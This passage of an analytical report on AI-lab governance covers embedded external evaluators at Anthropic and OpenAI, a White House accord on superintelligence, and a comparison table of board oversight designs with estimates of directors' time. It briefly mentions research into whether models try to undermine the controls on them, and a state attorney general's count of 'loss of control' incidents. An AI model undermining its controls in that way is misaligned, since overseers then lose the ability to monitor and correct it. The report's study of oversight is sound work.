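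Anthropic began giving outside evaluators access to its internal systems in October, starting with METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. Six METR employees have office space, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Clubic reports that Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, though Anthropic says it will generally try to share such details when there is a strong reason. The six aren't allowed to share what they learn, even with METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects.

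METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and company practices without Anthropic's approval. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) explains that the company can insist on removing information in narrow categories agreed in advance, but METR can then say publicly whether it thinks the removals were justified. This is an advance, since every developer in the study of twelve frameworks scored zero on promising not to interfere with outsiders' findings. Reuters had reported days earlier that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish, so Anthropic may not have gone this far willingly.

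Other evaluators get less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report and needs the company's permission to publish. Anthropic also plans a middle level, in which evaluators could publish without permission but would not have employee-like access.

Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should have no equity in the company they assess. METR seems to meet a high standard of financial independence, as it takes no funding from AI companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. Accenture, another of Anthropic's evaluators, is harder to call independent because, Tom's Hardware reports, it and Anthropic have each committed at least $1 billion to jointly developing new safeguards. Even METR depends on Anthropic for access,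 and critics of the approach object that AI companies choose their own reviewers.

OpenAI's programme, which started in November, gives each group the access its project needs. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says Apollo's team will investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on them, including when OpenAI uses the models internally. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR will assess alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

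These are useful subjects, and the July attack on Hugging Face began in the kind of internal testing that Apollo and METR are now allowed to see. But thezvi argues that the programme falls short of Altman's promise of employee-level access, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also described it as much more restrictive than promised. Apollo did secure the right to disclose the limits on its work, so readers of its reports should at least be able to tell what it wasn't allowed to examine.

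Evaluators can't stop anything at either company. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," and he expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. Krell offers no data, and six good researchers with a narrow question might learn a great deal, though they can't watch every test.

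Anthropic compares its evaluators to the government examiners who work inside large banks, but says the comparison is imperfect. Bank examiners have larger teams and a regulator's authority, and they still miss problems. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost about $6.2 billion on trades by a group that included a trader nicknamed the London Whale, even though federal examiners were stationed at the bank. Senate investigators later found that the bank had left important data out of its reports to the examiners. An evaluator who relies on an AI developer's logs could also be missing important data.

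Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have said that its evaluators will report directly to the board. Direct reporting would take little effort to set up. Evaluators could brief the safety committee monthly without executives present and give it findings too sensitive to publish.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, so a company that breaks it risks embarrassment or political trouble but no legal penalty.

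Most frontier developers already had a suitable board committee, so the accord will make a difference only if these committees get more time, staff or power.

The promise of outside scrutiny has had more visible results. Anthropic and OpenAI have connected their evaluators to the accord. Google, Meta and xAI do not appear to have announced anything comparable to METR's access at Anthropic.

Anthropic describes the pledge as a commitment to work with "independent external auditors or evaluators". An auditor normally checks a company against a fixed set of rules and gives an overall opinion, while an evaluator may study only one question, such as whether a monitoring system works. If either satisfies the pledge, a developer could keep it with a series of narrow studies, without ever getting an overall assessment of its safety controls.

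Governments can also use lawsuits to force a company to hand over documents that no evaluator's contract covers. California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro. Lawsuits can take years, however, and usually start after the harm.

### Which designs would save directors time

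The table compares the designs. Some entries describe proposals that no frontier developer has adopted.

| Design | Who serves, and for how long | What they can see | What they can stop | Who can remove them | How it could fail | Effect on directors' time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| External ethics board | Outside experts, usually part-time | What the contract allows | Releases, if its decisions are binding | Depends on its charter | The company ignores it or limits its information | Could replace some |
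| Meta's Oversight Board | Part-time members with permanent staff | Case files and Meta's answers | Meta's decisions on individual posts | Its trustees, but not over a decision on content | Meta withholds information or changes policy alone | Little, as it mainly reviews staff decisions |
| Internal audit | Full-time employees | Almost all records | Nothing directly | The audit committee, for the head of audit | Auditors lack AI expertise or grow close to executives | Could replace some checking |
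| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Trustees with other jobs | Reports on models and safeguards (2025 policy) | Nothing directly, but it can change the directors | Trustees elect successors; shareholders could change the trust | It acts too slowly, or shareholders weaken it | Little |
| Protected safety teams | Full-time employees | Models and test results | Nothing directly | The company, but only for good reason | The company closes or sidelines the team | Could reduce checking |
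| Embedded evaluators | Outside specialists, for months or longer | Much of what risk staff see at Anthropic; less at OpenAI | Nothing | The company, by ending or not renewing the agreement | Too few people, or too little access | Adds reading |
| White House accord | Directors on a committee, and an outside auditor | Depends on the company | Depends on the company | Shareholders for directors; the company for auditors | Nobody enforces it | Adds committee work and reading |

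A binding ethics board could save directors the most time, by taking over decisions on releases. Under the earlier assumptions, studying six releases a year takes a director 90 hours. With an ethics board, directors could read its conclusions instead of every system card. They would still have to follow releases, because they would remain legally responsible for the company and the law may limit how much power they can hand to outsiders. They would also have to be confident that the ethics board was competent.

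Auditors could handle routine checks, such as reviewing a sample of engineers' decisions about test settings, which would otherwise take a director about 30 hours a year. Protected safety teams would write as many reports as before, but directors could trust the reports more and might need to spend less time looking for what executives had left out.

Embedded evaluators do thousands of hours of work that no director could do, but their reports add to the pile. Suppose that OpenAI's four groups each write three reports a year of 40 pages. If a director reads 20 pages an hour and spends as long again asking questions, the extra work is:

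4 groups × 3 reports × (40 pages ÷ 20 pages an hour) × 2 = 48 hours a year

That is 18% of the 260 hours OpenAI reported for its directors in 2024. Analysts who work for the board could reduce it to an hour or two by comparing the evaluators' findings with the company's claims and listing the discrepancies. The directors would again be relying on a summary, but the executives couldn't dismiss the people who wrote it.
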